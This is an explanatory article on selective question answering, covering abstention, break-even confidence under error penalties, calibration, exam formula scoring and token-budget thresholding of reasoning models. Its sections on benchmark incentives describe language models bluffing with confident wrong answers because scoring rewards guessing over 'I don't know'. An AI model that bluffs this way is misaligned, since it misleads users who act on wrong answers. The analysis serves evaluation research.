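# Selective question answering with abstention: evaluating reasoning models when wrong answers carry a cost

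## Abstention, confidence and the cost of a wrong answer

In selective question answering, a system may either answer a question or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", and an abstention scores better than a mistake. Most benchmarks for language models instead give credit for correct answers and zero for both mistakes and abstentions, so a guess with a one-in-fifty chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule encourages guessing and that a penalty for mistakes changes the incentive.

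For someone who acts on the answer, a wrong drug dose or filing deadline may be much worse than no answer. A test that accounts for this has to measure both how often the system is right and how well it separates its good answers from its bad ones. The measures for this predate language models, and most of them are simple arithmetic.

### Answering, and releasing the answer

A selective system consists of an answerer and a rule for releasing answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write this as a pair (f, g). The answerer f produces a candidate f(x) for the input x. The selection function g is 1 if the system should release the candidate and 0 if it should abstain. In practice g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. The definitions below apply whether the release rule is a separate program or the answering model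 writes "I don't know" itself.

Suppose a test has N questions and the system gets C right and E wrong, abstaining on the rest.

- Coverage is the share of questions it answers, (C + E)/N.
- Selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, E/(C + E). A system that never answers has no selective risk at all, since the denominator is zero.

Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, illustrate the trade-off with a model that is 70% accurate when it answers everything. Adding a release rule raises its accuracy to 85% but cuts coverage to 71%. On 100 questions, the model then gives about 60 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 70 and 30 before. The rule therefore withholds about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which neither percentage measures.

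Coverage or selective risk alone is easy to game. A system that answers one easy question and abstains on 99 others can have a selective risk of zero. Researchers therefore move the threshold from strict to lenient and plot risk against coverage at each setting, which gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve normally rises as coverage increases, because a lenient threshold lets in weaker answers, but it can start high and then fall if the model's most confident answers include some bad mistakes. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which has its own problems.

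A selective question-answering system should abstain whenever it would get the question wrong, even if the question is easy for someone else. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, distinguish this from spotting unanswerable questions, which no reader could answer from the passage supplied.

### From character readers to language models

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the basic theory for machines that read printed characters. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both of the papers that matter here, from 1957 and 1970. The machines read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, and worn printing made some numerals ambiguous. Chow gave the machine the option to reject a character and pass it on for a second scan or a human look. Each outcome had a cost: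 highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection, lowest for a correct reading. The rule that minimises expected cost turns out to need only one number per character, the probability of the likeliest reading. The machine accepts that reading if its probability is at least

(cost of error − cost of rejection) / (cost of error − cost of correct reading)

and otherwise rejects.

In a 1970 paper, Chow studied what happens as this threshold tightens. Suppose the machine accepts any character with at most a 30% chance of error. Rejecting 100 more characters right at that limit removes about 30 errors but also discards about 70 correct readings. At a 5% limit, another 100 rejections remove only about 5 errors. Further rejections therefore remove fewer errors as the threshold tightens, so eliminating the last few errors tends to require many rejections. Chow also showed that one can calculate the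 error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any readings against the truth. Both results assume that the machine's probabilities are correct, which was already a strong assumption for character readers and is a stronger one for language models.

El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They asked when a learner can guarantee zero error and still answer on some inputs. They studied an idealised setting in which the labels contain no noise and some classifier in the family under consideration gets everything right. If the family is finite, the learner can guarantee zero error by abstaining wherever the classifiers that fit its training data disagree, and the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the family is infinite, guaranteeing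 zero error can require abstaining on everything, which happens even with linear classifiers for some distributions of data.

Deep neural networks came into the picture with Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They doubted that users can often name sensible costs, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver: what is the price of a needless handover, in units of crashes? Their user names a tolerable error rate instead, and the method looks for a threshold that respects it. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error rate of 2% while still answering for almost 60% of images. (An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.)

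Several problems are called selective prediction. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers (2021)* contrasts Chow's cost-based problem with maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification (2024)* pairs this risk-limited problem with the reverse, minimising selective risk subject to a minimum coverage set by the user.

Kamath and colleagues applied this framework to question answering with neural networks. They trained a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages and tested it on an even mixture of familiar questions and questions from a different dataset. When they used the model's own probability for its answer as the confidence score, the model could answer 48% of questions at 80% accuracy. A small separate classifier, trained to predict the model's mistakes from features such as answer length and the top five probabilities,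 raised this to 56%. A perfect selector working with the same answers would have reached 75%, so the remaining gap comes entirely from failing to recognise which answers are right.

### Where a reasoning model's confidence comes from

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It writes these steps in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens is a convenient measure of the computation it has used. Experimenters can fix that number in advance as a token budget. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) enforces a budget by adding "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop early, and by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning when the budget runs out.

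The model then assigns a probability to each token of its answer as it writes. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Software normally adds their logarithms, or log-probabilities, instead, which gives the same information without producing tiny numbers. If the three digits of an answer have probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the product is about 0.84 and the log-probabilities sum to about −0.18. Longer answers have more factors below one, which tends to lower the sum, so sums are easiest to compare when all answers have the same length.

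A confidence score can also come from showing the model its own proposed answer and comparing the weight it gives to "True" and "False" as the next word, as Terven and colleagues do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ask the model for a confidence figure. Whether a score between 0 and 1 behaves like a probability of being right has to be tested.

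### The break-even confidence

When is it worth answering? Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is the error penalty. Let p be the probability that the candidate answer is right. Answering then earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is the better choice when p(1 + λ) − λ is above 0, which means

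p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, τ (tau). At λ = 0 it is 0, so a model should always guess. It rises to 0.5 at λ = 1, where the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, then to 0.8 at λ = 4 and about 0.952 at λ = 20. Wang and colleagues use penalties up to λ = 100, where a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The penalty that corresponds to a given break-even confidence is λ = τ/(1 − τ).

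Papers write this scoring in at least three equivalent ways. The table gives the general form and the case λ = 4, τ = 0.8.

| Scoring | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | At τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty form | 1 | 0 | −λ | 1, 0, −4 |
| Threshold form | 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | 0.2, 0, −0.8 |
| Partial-credit form | 1 | τ | 0 | 1, 0.8, 0 |

Multiplying the penalty form by 1 − τ gives the threshold form, which Terven and colleagues use. A correct answer then earns 1 − τ, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake earns −λ(1 − τ), which equals −τ because λ = τ/(1 − τ). Adding τ to all three scores gives the partial-credit form. Multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each does not change which option is best, so all three forms have the same break-even point and rank any two systems the same way on the same questions.

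The two forms produce scores that look different. Partial credit never produces a negative score, and a system that abstains on everything earns τ per question, which at τ = 0.8 might look like a good result. The choice of form also matters when averaging over several penalties. In the penalty form, a mistake at λ = 20 weighs twenty times as much as one at λ = 1, so the harshest setting dominates the average. In the threshold form, the same two mistakes lower the score by 0.95 and 0.5 relative to abstaining. Two papers using different forms could therefore rank two systems the same way at every penalty but differently on average.

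This all assumes that abstaining carries no penalty. If it does, the same algebra gives a break-even probability of (abstain − wrong)/(correct − wrong), which is Chow's formula with points in place of costs. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 and an abstention loses 0.2, answering scores better on average when p is above 0.4. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that refusals carry a penalty in some settings but leave it out of their scoring.

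### Two systems on one hundred questions

Suppose System A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while System B answers only 60 and gets 52 right. The table uses the penalties that Jurayj and colleagues call Exam, Jeopardy and High-Stakes odds.

| | System A | System B | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 40 / 0 | 52 / 8 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 0% |
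| Selective risk | 40% | 13.3% | undefined |
| Points at λ = 0 | 60 | 52 | 0 |
| Points at λ = 1 | 20 | 44 | 0 |
| Points at λ = 20 | −740 | −108 | 0 |

A conventional leaderboard ranks A first. With a penalty of one point per mistake (λ = 1), B's total is more than double A's, and at λ = 20 a model that abstained on every question would outscore both. Dividing each total by 100 gives net utility, the average number of points per question, which is 0.20 for A and 0.44 for B at λ = 1.

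B overtakes A at quite a low penalty. A scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 52 − 8λ, so they tie at λ = 0.25. If B were simply A with a release rule, the 40 answers B withholds would contain 8 right and 32 wrong, making them 20% accurate. Releasing them would raise the score only if the break-even confidence were below 0.2, and at λ = 0.25 it is exactly 0.2.

B in turn scores worse than answering nothing once λ passes 6.5. At λ = 6.5, the break-even confidence τ is 0.867, which equals B's accuracy on the questions it answers. Terven and colleagues show that utility in the threshold form equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ), so any system scores better than answering nothing only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds τ.

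B may still be useful when errors are penalized very heavily, despite its score in the bottom row. That score, at λ = 20, reflects a threshold that released 60 answers. If B's 15 most confident answers are all correct, a stricter threshold that released only those would score 15 points. The table doesn't show whether they are, because it omits how B ranked its answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

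Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. Scores are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. They discriminate well when they rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are.

In a hypothetical example, models M and N each get 60 of 100 questions right. M attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, while N attaches 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one. M is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so any threshold releases either all of its answers or none. N is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.9 releases all 60 of its right answers and none of the 40 wrong ones.

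Three measures are in common use.

- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Zero is best.
- The Brier score is the average of (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
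- ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Ranking by coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| ROC AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

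M does better on two of the three measures, even though its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to release. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved. Expected calibration error also depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins instead of ten, all of N's answers fall into the same bin and its error drops from 0.37 to 0.31, although the model is the same.

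Calibration doesn't matter for drawing a risk-coverage curve, because only the order of the confidence scores counts, as Geifman and El-Yaniv noted in defending the use of raw network outputs. It matters a great deal when the threshold is calculated from the penalty. At λ = 4, the break-even confidence is 0.8. All of N's scores exceed it, so N answers every question and gets −100 points, whereas a threshold of 0.9 would have earned it 60. M abstains on every question and gets 0 points, which is the best result its confidence scores allow.

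Labelled examples can repair N if they are used to fit a curve that maps its raw scores to observed frequencies. As long as the curve always rises, the ranking stays the same. No such curve can help M. Real models also tend to be more miscalibrated on some questions than on others, which makes the ranking worse too. Kamath and colleagues found that their model was more overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones, so some of its wrong answers to unfamiliar questions ranked above correct answers to familiar ones.

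### Two meanings of "risk", and four ways to test

The word "risk" has several meanings in this literature. El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for the average loss on the inputs a system accepts, which is an error rate when every mistake counts as 1. Jurayj and colleagues use it for the penalty, since wrong answers lose points in their settings with "non-zero response risk". Chow uses it for an expected cost over all inputs. Chow's error rate is also a share of all inputs, so System B's would be 8%, compared with a selective risk of 13.3%. From here on, "selective risk" means the share of released answers that are wrong, and "error penalty" means the amount deducted for a mistake.

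Researchers who agree on these definitions still test reasoning models in four different ways:

- Require an answer to every question and report the share that are right, which amounts to setting λ to zero.
- Let the model reason, read out a confidence score afterwards, and release only the answers that clear a threshold.
- Name a tolerable error rate first, and choose the threshold so that the system stays below it with high probability.
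- State the penalty in the question itself, an arrangement known as an open rubric, and let the model decide whether to answer.

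## The case for requiring an answer to every question

The best argument for making a model answer every question is that it separates the model's ability from its caution. Suppose a developer runs the same model twice on a 100-question test, telling it to be careful the second time, and it abstains on 30 questions in that run. Any score that allows abstention will probably differ between the two runs, although the model's knowledge is the same. If the model has to answer everything both times, most of that difference should go away. A researcher checking whether a new training method improved a model's chemistry would want this kind of test, because it measures the answerer f without the selection function g.

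Forced answers also remove the need to agree on an error penalty. A system that answers all N questions and gets C right scores

C − λ(N − C) = (1 + λ)C − λN.

If every system must answer all N questions, the one with the most right answers ranks first whatever λ is. Once systems can abstain, the ranking can depend on λ, as when Systems A and B above changed places at λ = 0.25. Somebody then has to choose λ, and any choice looks somewhat arbitrary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) criticize accuracy-only scoring but concede that matching the penalty to real-world harm is impractical, since the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The drawback of requiring answers is that the score ignores how well a model's confidence picks out its right answers, so Models M and N above would tie.

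Some wrong answers also do little harm. If a failed attempt wastes only the time to run and check it, and that time is worth 1% of the value of a success, then an attempt with a 2% chance of working is worth making. Code with tests is the obvious example. SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 software problems from GitHub, runs unit tests on each patch a model writes, and a user with the same tests could throw away the patches that fail. However, this depends on having tests that catch the errors. A programmer with a new bug often has none, and a plausible but wrong patch then takes at least some time to debug. So the argument supports a penalty near zero for work with reliable checks, but not for coding in general.

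### What exam boards learned from penalizing guesses

People who design exams have argued about this for much longer. The standard penalty on multiple-choice tests is called formula scoring, or the correction for guessing, and *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 thesis, dates its use to the early 1900s. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the original reasoning. Assume that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random. With four options, about three guesses fail for each one that succeeds, so the examiner takes off one point for every three wrong answers. With k options, R right answers and W wrong ones, the score is

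R − W/(k − 1).

An examinee with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a five-option test therefore gets 25 − 12/4 = 22.

This is the penalty form of selective scoring with λ = 1/(k − 1), which makes the break-even confidence τ equal to 1/k. With five options, the penalty is 1/4 and the break-even confidence is 0.2. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so it neither gains nor loses points on average. Anyone who can rule out an option should answer. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee eliminates one wrong choice on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the rest. The average result is 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 1⅔ points. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that for a rational test-taker who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice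 Items* (2023) describes the partial-credit form of the same rule, which E. F. Lindquist proposed in 1951. It deducts nothing and gives 1/k of a point for each blank.

Unlike the penalties in selective question answering, the correction for guessing therefore cancels the average gain from luck and doesn't reflect the harm a wrong answer might do. It nearly vanishes for open-ended questions. For example, if a birthday is treated as a choice among 365 dates, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/364 of a point.

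On average, the correction can't change the ranking of examinees much. If examinees answer every question when there is no penalty, and under the penalty guess at least whenever they can rule out an option, their expected formula score is a linear function of the number of right answers they would be expected to get without the penalty. The correction's possible benefit is less noise in the scores. A blind guess on a five-option question earns 1 point with probability 1/5 and loses 1/4 point with probability 4/5, which gives an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. Leaving twenty such questions blank instead of guessing blindly therefore avoids random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

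This benefit depends on which questions people leave blank. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, considered it usually "totally implausible" that examinees either know an answer or guess at random, but found formula scoring clearly superior under a different assumption. In the 1975 article of the same name, the assumption is that people omit only questions they would otherwise guess at blindly. The evidence on that is mixed. According to Frary's review, when Cross and Frary (1977) had examinees answer the questions they had omitted, the examinees did better than chance, and their gains were related to personality. Angoff and Schrader (1984) used large samples and saw no reason to expect better-than-chance results, though Albanese (1986) reanalysed their data and found such results in one phase of the study.

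More recent evidence comes from Dutch medical schools, which used to give students a 200-question progress test that deducted points for wrong answers and offered a "question mark" option worth zero points. They replaced it with an adaptive test, which has no question mark option and uses software to choose questions based on the student's earlier answers. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both tests. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had chosen the question mark more often generally did better on the new one. In the first-year group, choosing it one standard deviation more often was associated with an adaptive score 0.47 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.22 in the fifth-year group.

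If the students had left blank only the questions they had no idea about, the number of blanks should have made little difference. Many of them therefore probably knew more than their penalized scores suggested. However, a cluster analysis found a reverse effect in the fifth year. Most of the adaptive tests also came later, so students who learned more in between could account for part of the gap. Van Wijk and colleagues also cite a Dutch study by Ravesloot and colleagues, in which the tendency to use the question mark accounted for 8% of the variance in penalized scores.

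It is less clear that this tendency reflects an attitude to risk. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* (Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) compared Portuguese medical students' questionnaire replies with their results on two exams of 100 true/false questions each, one with 172 students and the other with 157. General willingness to take risks did not predict blanks in either exam. Aversion to ambiguity in medicine predicted blanks in the immunology exam, where students at both extremes left more of them, but not in the microbiology exam. Earlier studies of risk attitude also had conflicting results. Still, the students left more than a third of the questions blank on average, even though a coin-flip guess on a true/false question loses no marks on average under this scoring. Whatever the cause, many people don't seem to treat the penalty as the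 formula assumes.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that exams should count only right answers, because this discourages blanks and is robust to differences in motivation and to people misjudging their own uncertainty. The SAT, the US college admission test, adopted this rule in 2016. Until then, it had five options per question and penalized each wrong answer. The College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) justifies the change as a way to remove test-taking strategies that are irrelevant to what the test measures, and to help students use their time efficiently. A model summarized by the Paris School of Economics offers some theoretical support. In it, an examiner who wants to estimate ability from a long test should induce everyone to answer, if necessary by deducting points for blanks.

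How much of this applies to language models depends on what the test is for. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (2017) lists among the arguments for counting right answers that it suits a test of all the knowledge students have, rather than just the knowledge they are confident enough to use. An exam board may reasonably want to measure all of a student's knowledge without caution affecting the score. A hospital that lets a model answer questions from staff needs something closer to a test of the knowledge the model is confident enough to use, because the model's caution determines which wrong answers the staff see.

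### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The formula for break-even confidence implies that a model should guess when λ is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, which covers any set of beliefs about any number of possible answers.

Suppose a question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader scores each response 0 or 1, with every abstention scoring 0 and at least one other response scoring 1. The test-taker knows this but doesn't know which responses score 1, so its beliefs are a probability distribution over the possible graders. The claim is that no abstention has the highest expected score under any such distribution.

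The proof takes a few lines. An abstention earns 0 under every grader, so its expected score is 0. The expected score of any other response r is the probability that r earns the point. Since at least one response earns it under every grader,

Σ Pr(r earns the point) ≥ Pr(some response earns the point) = 1,

where the sum runs over all the responses that aren't abstentions. A finite sum that is at least 1 must have a term above 0. The response with that term has a positive expected score and therefore beats every abstention. With m such responses, the best of them has an expected score of at least 1/m.

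If a test-taker knows nothing about a person's birthday, guessing any one of 365 dates has an expected score of about 0.0027. Over 10,000 such questions, guessing has an expected total of about 27 points, while abstaining earns none. The result doesn't require the test-taker's beliefs to be accurate, and Kalai and colleagues point out that it also holds for models that can search the web, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

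The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention is right. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) contains many questions for which the correct answer is that nobody can tell from the information given. Choosing that option earns the point, so it isn't an abstention in the sense of the proof. The result also describes the best strategy for maximizing the score, but doesn't show that any particular model follows it.

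These objections apply to benchmarks that let a model say "I don't know" and then mark that response wrong. A cautious model loses points for abstaining, so the score combines knowledge and caution, which forced answers were supposed to prevent. The objections don't apply to a test that really does require an answer, since guessing is expected there.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how common this is. They took the benchmarks from two curated leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Removing duplicates left ten benchmarks.

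| How the benchmark grades | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or equivalence | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks on whether the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Unit tests | SWE-bench | None |
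| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which uses real conversations with chatbots, but its rubric may still favour guessing. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore easily score lower than an answer containing hallucinations.

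Language models also grade the answers in several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, even in mathematics. Because a wrong answer may also earn the point, bluffing is more attractive than the proof implies.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and they were chosen for their influence, not at random. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some of them allow "I don't know". But the influential benchmarks are the right ones to examine here, because they are what developers see when they compare models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

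### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small reasoning models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest follow from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
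| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Points per 100 questions at λ = 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 |
| Points per 100 questions at λ = 1 | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, although it makes almost three times as many errors. The two models tie when

22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ,

which gives λ = 2/49, or about 0.041. Any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the true crossover could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, but all of these are very small. Even the correction for guessing on a five-option exam, which is meant only to cancel luck, is about six times the central figure. Someone would have to regard 24 wrong answers as less bad than losing one right answer to prefer o4-mini's results.

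Neither model does well in absolute terms. At λ = 1, a system that abstained on every question would outscore both, and o4-mini's score is negative once λ exceeds 0.32. The example shows that the ranking is fragile, but it doesn't show that gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions are good enough for any particular use.

A defender of forced answers could fairly object that this test did not force answers, since gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22% while abstaining on 52 of every 100 questions. If it had been required to guess on those 52, it would have needed only two correct guesses to match o4-mini's accuracy, a success rate of just under 4%. It may well know as much as o4-mini or more. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by accuracy when they are free to abstain, but much weaker evidence against requiring them to answer. Finding out which model knows more would require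 running the test again with an instruction to always give a best guess.

### Reporting accuracy beside other numbers

The natural reply is to keep accuracy and report other numbers alongside it, as some benchmarks already do. Humanity's Last Exam reports both accuracy and calibration error, and OpenAI's SimpleQA table lists errors and abstentions separately. A reader who has the percentages of correct answers, errors and abstentions can calculate the score at any penalty, as above, so nothing is lost by including accuracy.

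Kalai and colleagues answer that people don't give the numbers equal weight. Leaderboards rank models by their average accuracy over many benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to improve accuracy at the expense of the other numbers. The paper quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". It also compares abstention with fixing a simpler flaw, a chatbot's habit of starting its replies with "Certainly". One extra test is enough to discourage that habit because, unlike abstaining, dropping the word doesn't affect scores on other benchmarks.

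Abstaining can lower a model's leaderboard score even when one of the benchmarks penalizes errors heavily. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten benchmarks of 100 questions each. Nine count right answers, and the tenth also deducts a point for each mistake. Each benchmark has 20 questions that a model has only a 10% chance of getting right. If the model abstains on all of these, it loses an expected 2 points on each of the first nine benchmarks, or 18 in total. On the tenth, guessing would have earned 2 points and lost 18, so abstaining saves 16. The model's total across the ten benchmarks therefore falls by 2 points. To avoid this loss without guessing everywhere, the model would have to behave differently on the tenth benchmark, for instance because its questions stated the penalty.

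This establishes an incentive, but it is harder to say how strongly it affects developers. OpenAI writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and the evidence that leaderboards shape training is mostly circumstantial: developers publish these scores, and the scoring rewards guessing. The SimpleQA figures are a counterexample of sorts. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored two points below an older model on accuracy but made about a third as many errors. A company can evidently accept a slightly lower headline score in exchange for far fewer errors, though this would be easier if the score didn't fall.

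## Thresholding a reasoning model's confidence at different token budgets

The probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer show how strongly it favoured that answer over the alternatives. A forced-answer test ignores these probabilities. In the second way of testing, the model still answers every question, but the tester withholds the answers with low probabilities. The tester doesn't have to retrain the model or teach it to write "I don't know".

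Jurayj and colleagues say they were the first to threshold a reasoning model's confidence while varying how long it reasons. Earlier work had found that longer reasoning improves accuracy on hard mathematics. They wanted to know whether it also makes a model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers are right.

### From a token budget to a released answer

For one question and one token budget, the procedure has four steps.

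1. The software holds the reasoning to the budget: it replaces an early end marker with "Wait" and inserts one when the budget runs out. The model then writes its answer.
2. The software adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. It converts the sum back into a probability.
4. It releases the answer if that probability is above the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The paper doesn't spell out the third step. It defines confidence as the sum of log-probabilities, which can't exceed zero, but its thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95 only make sense as probabilities. On the log scale, 0.5 and 0.95 are about −0.69 and −0.05. The three-digit answer in the earlier example, with a probability of about 0.84, would pass the 0.5 threshold but fail the 0.95 one. If all three digits are equally probable, each needs a probability of at least about 0.983 for the answer to pass the 0.95 threshold.

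The first step is called budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. In their example, a model asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry" counts two and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), forcing their model to continue raised its accuracy from 50% (15 of 30 problems) to 57% (17 of 30). The gains had flattened by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

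Adding "Wait" has not reliably improved accuracy in later tests. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), it can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, partly because models switch back and forth between answers. The other half of the technique, cutting reasoning short, lowers accuracy. Larger budgets cut less, which accounts for most of their apparent benefit. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) attributes the early gains from "Wait" largely to randomness. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), adding the word made a small model trained on a 4,000-token budget use more tokens, but the longer reasoning still didn't help.

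In any graph of performance against a forced token budget, the results at 1,000 tokens mostly show what a model does when its reasoning is cut short. An improvement between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens may therefore mean mainly that the model is cut short on fewer problems. This is a weaker finding than showing that extra thought improves an answer the model had already finished.

### Two models and thirty problems

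Jurayj and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, each with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the first on about 800,000 examples to imitate its much larger R1 model. Muennighoff and colleagues made the second by training an existing model on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

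The test set was the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. Budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100, giving 76 budgets and 2,280 answers per model. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always chose the most likely next token. The experiments took about four hours on four H100 processors, so repeating them would take little compute.

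With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose with the token budget at about the same rate for both. With a high threshold, they answered very few questions at small budgets and more as the budget grew.

The average confidence of R1-32B's correct answers also rose with the budget. This is slightly surprising, because larger budgets also added correct answers to harder problems, which could have pulled the average down. The result supports the idea that longer reasoning makes confidence more useful, but a threshold would work no better than before if confidence in wrong answers rose equally. In the paper's graphs, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly for R1-32B than for s1-32B.

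One result looks bad at first. At the higher thresholds, a larger budget sometimes lowered the accuracy of the released answers.

### Lower accuracy and a higher score

This can happen even if the model is getting better. Suppose a model with a small budget releases 6 answers out of 30, all of them right. With a larger budget, it releases 15 answers, of which 13 are right. These numbers are invented but follow the same pattern as the paper's results.

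| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 6 / 0 / 24 | 13 / 2 / 15 |
| Accuracy of released answers | 100% | 86.7% |
| Coverage | 20% | 50% |
| Net utility at λ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Net utility at λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Net utility at λ = 20 | 0.20 | −0.90 |

The larger budget adds 7 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Accuracy falls because only 78% of these nine answers are right, while all of the first six were. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the new answers still add 5 points to the total. With a penalty of λ points, they add 7 − 2λ, so the larger budget scores higher when the penalty is below 3.5 and lower when it is above.

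Jurayj and colleagues give the same explanation for the fall in accuracy and warn that accuracies at different coverages are not directly comparable. They also count accuracy as 0 when a model releases no answers, so the curves for high thresholds start at 0 and then jump. The jump doesn't mean that the model had been giving wrong answers.

### Odds borrowed from a quiz show

To compare budgets fairly, they scored both models at the three odds applied earlier to Systems A and B.

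| Setting | Penalty λ | Break-even confidence τ | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam odds | 0 | 0 | A wrong answer costs nothing, so the model should always guess |
| Jeopardy odds | 1 | 0.5 | A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns |
| High-Stakes odds | 20 | 0.952 | The model should answer only if it is almost certain |

The 0.95 threshold is almost exactly the break-even point for High-Stakes odds, while the best threshold for Jeopardy odds is 0.5 if the model's confidence is well calibrated.

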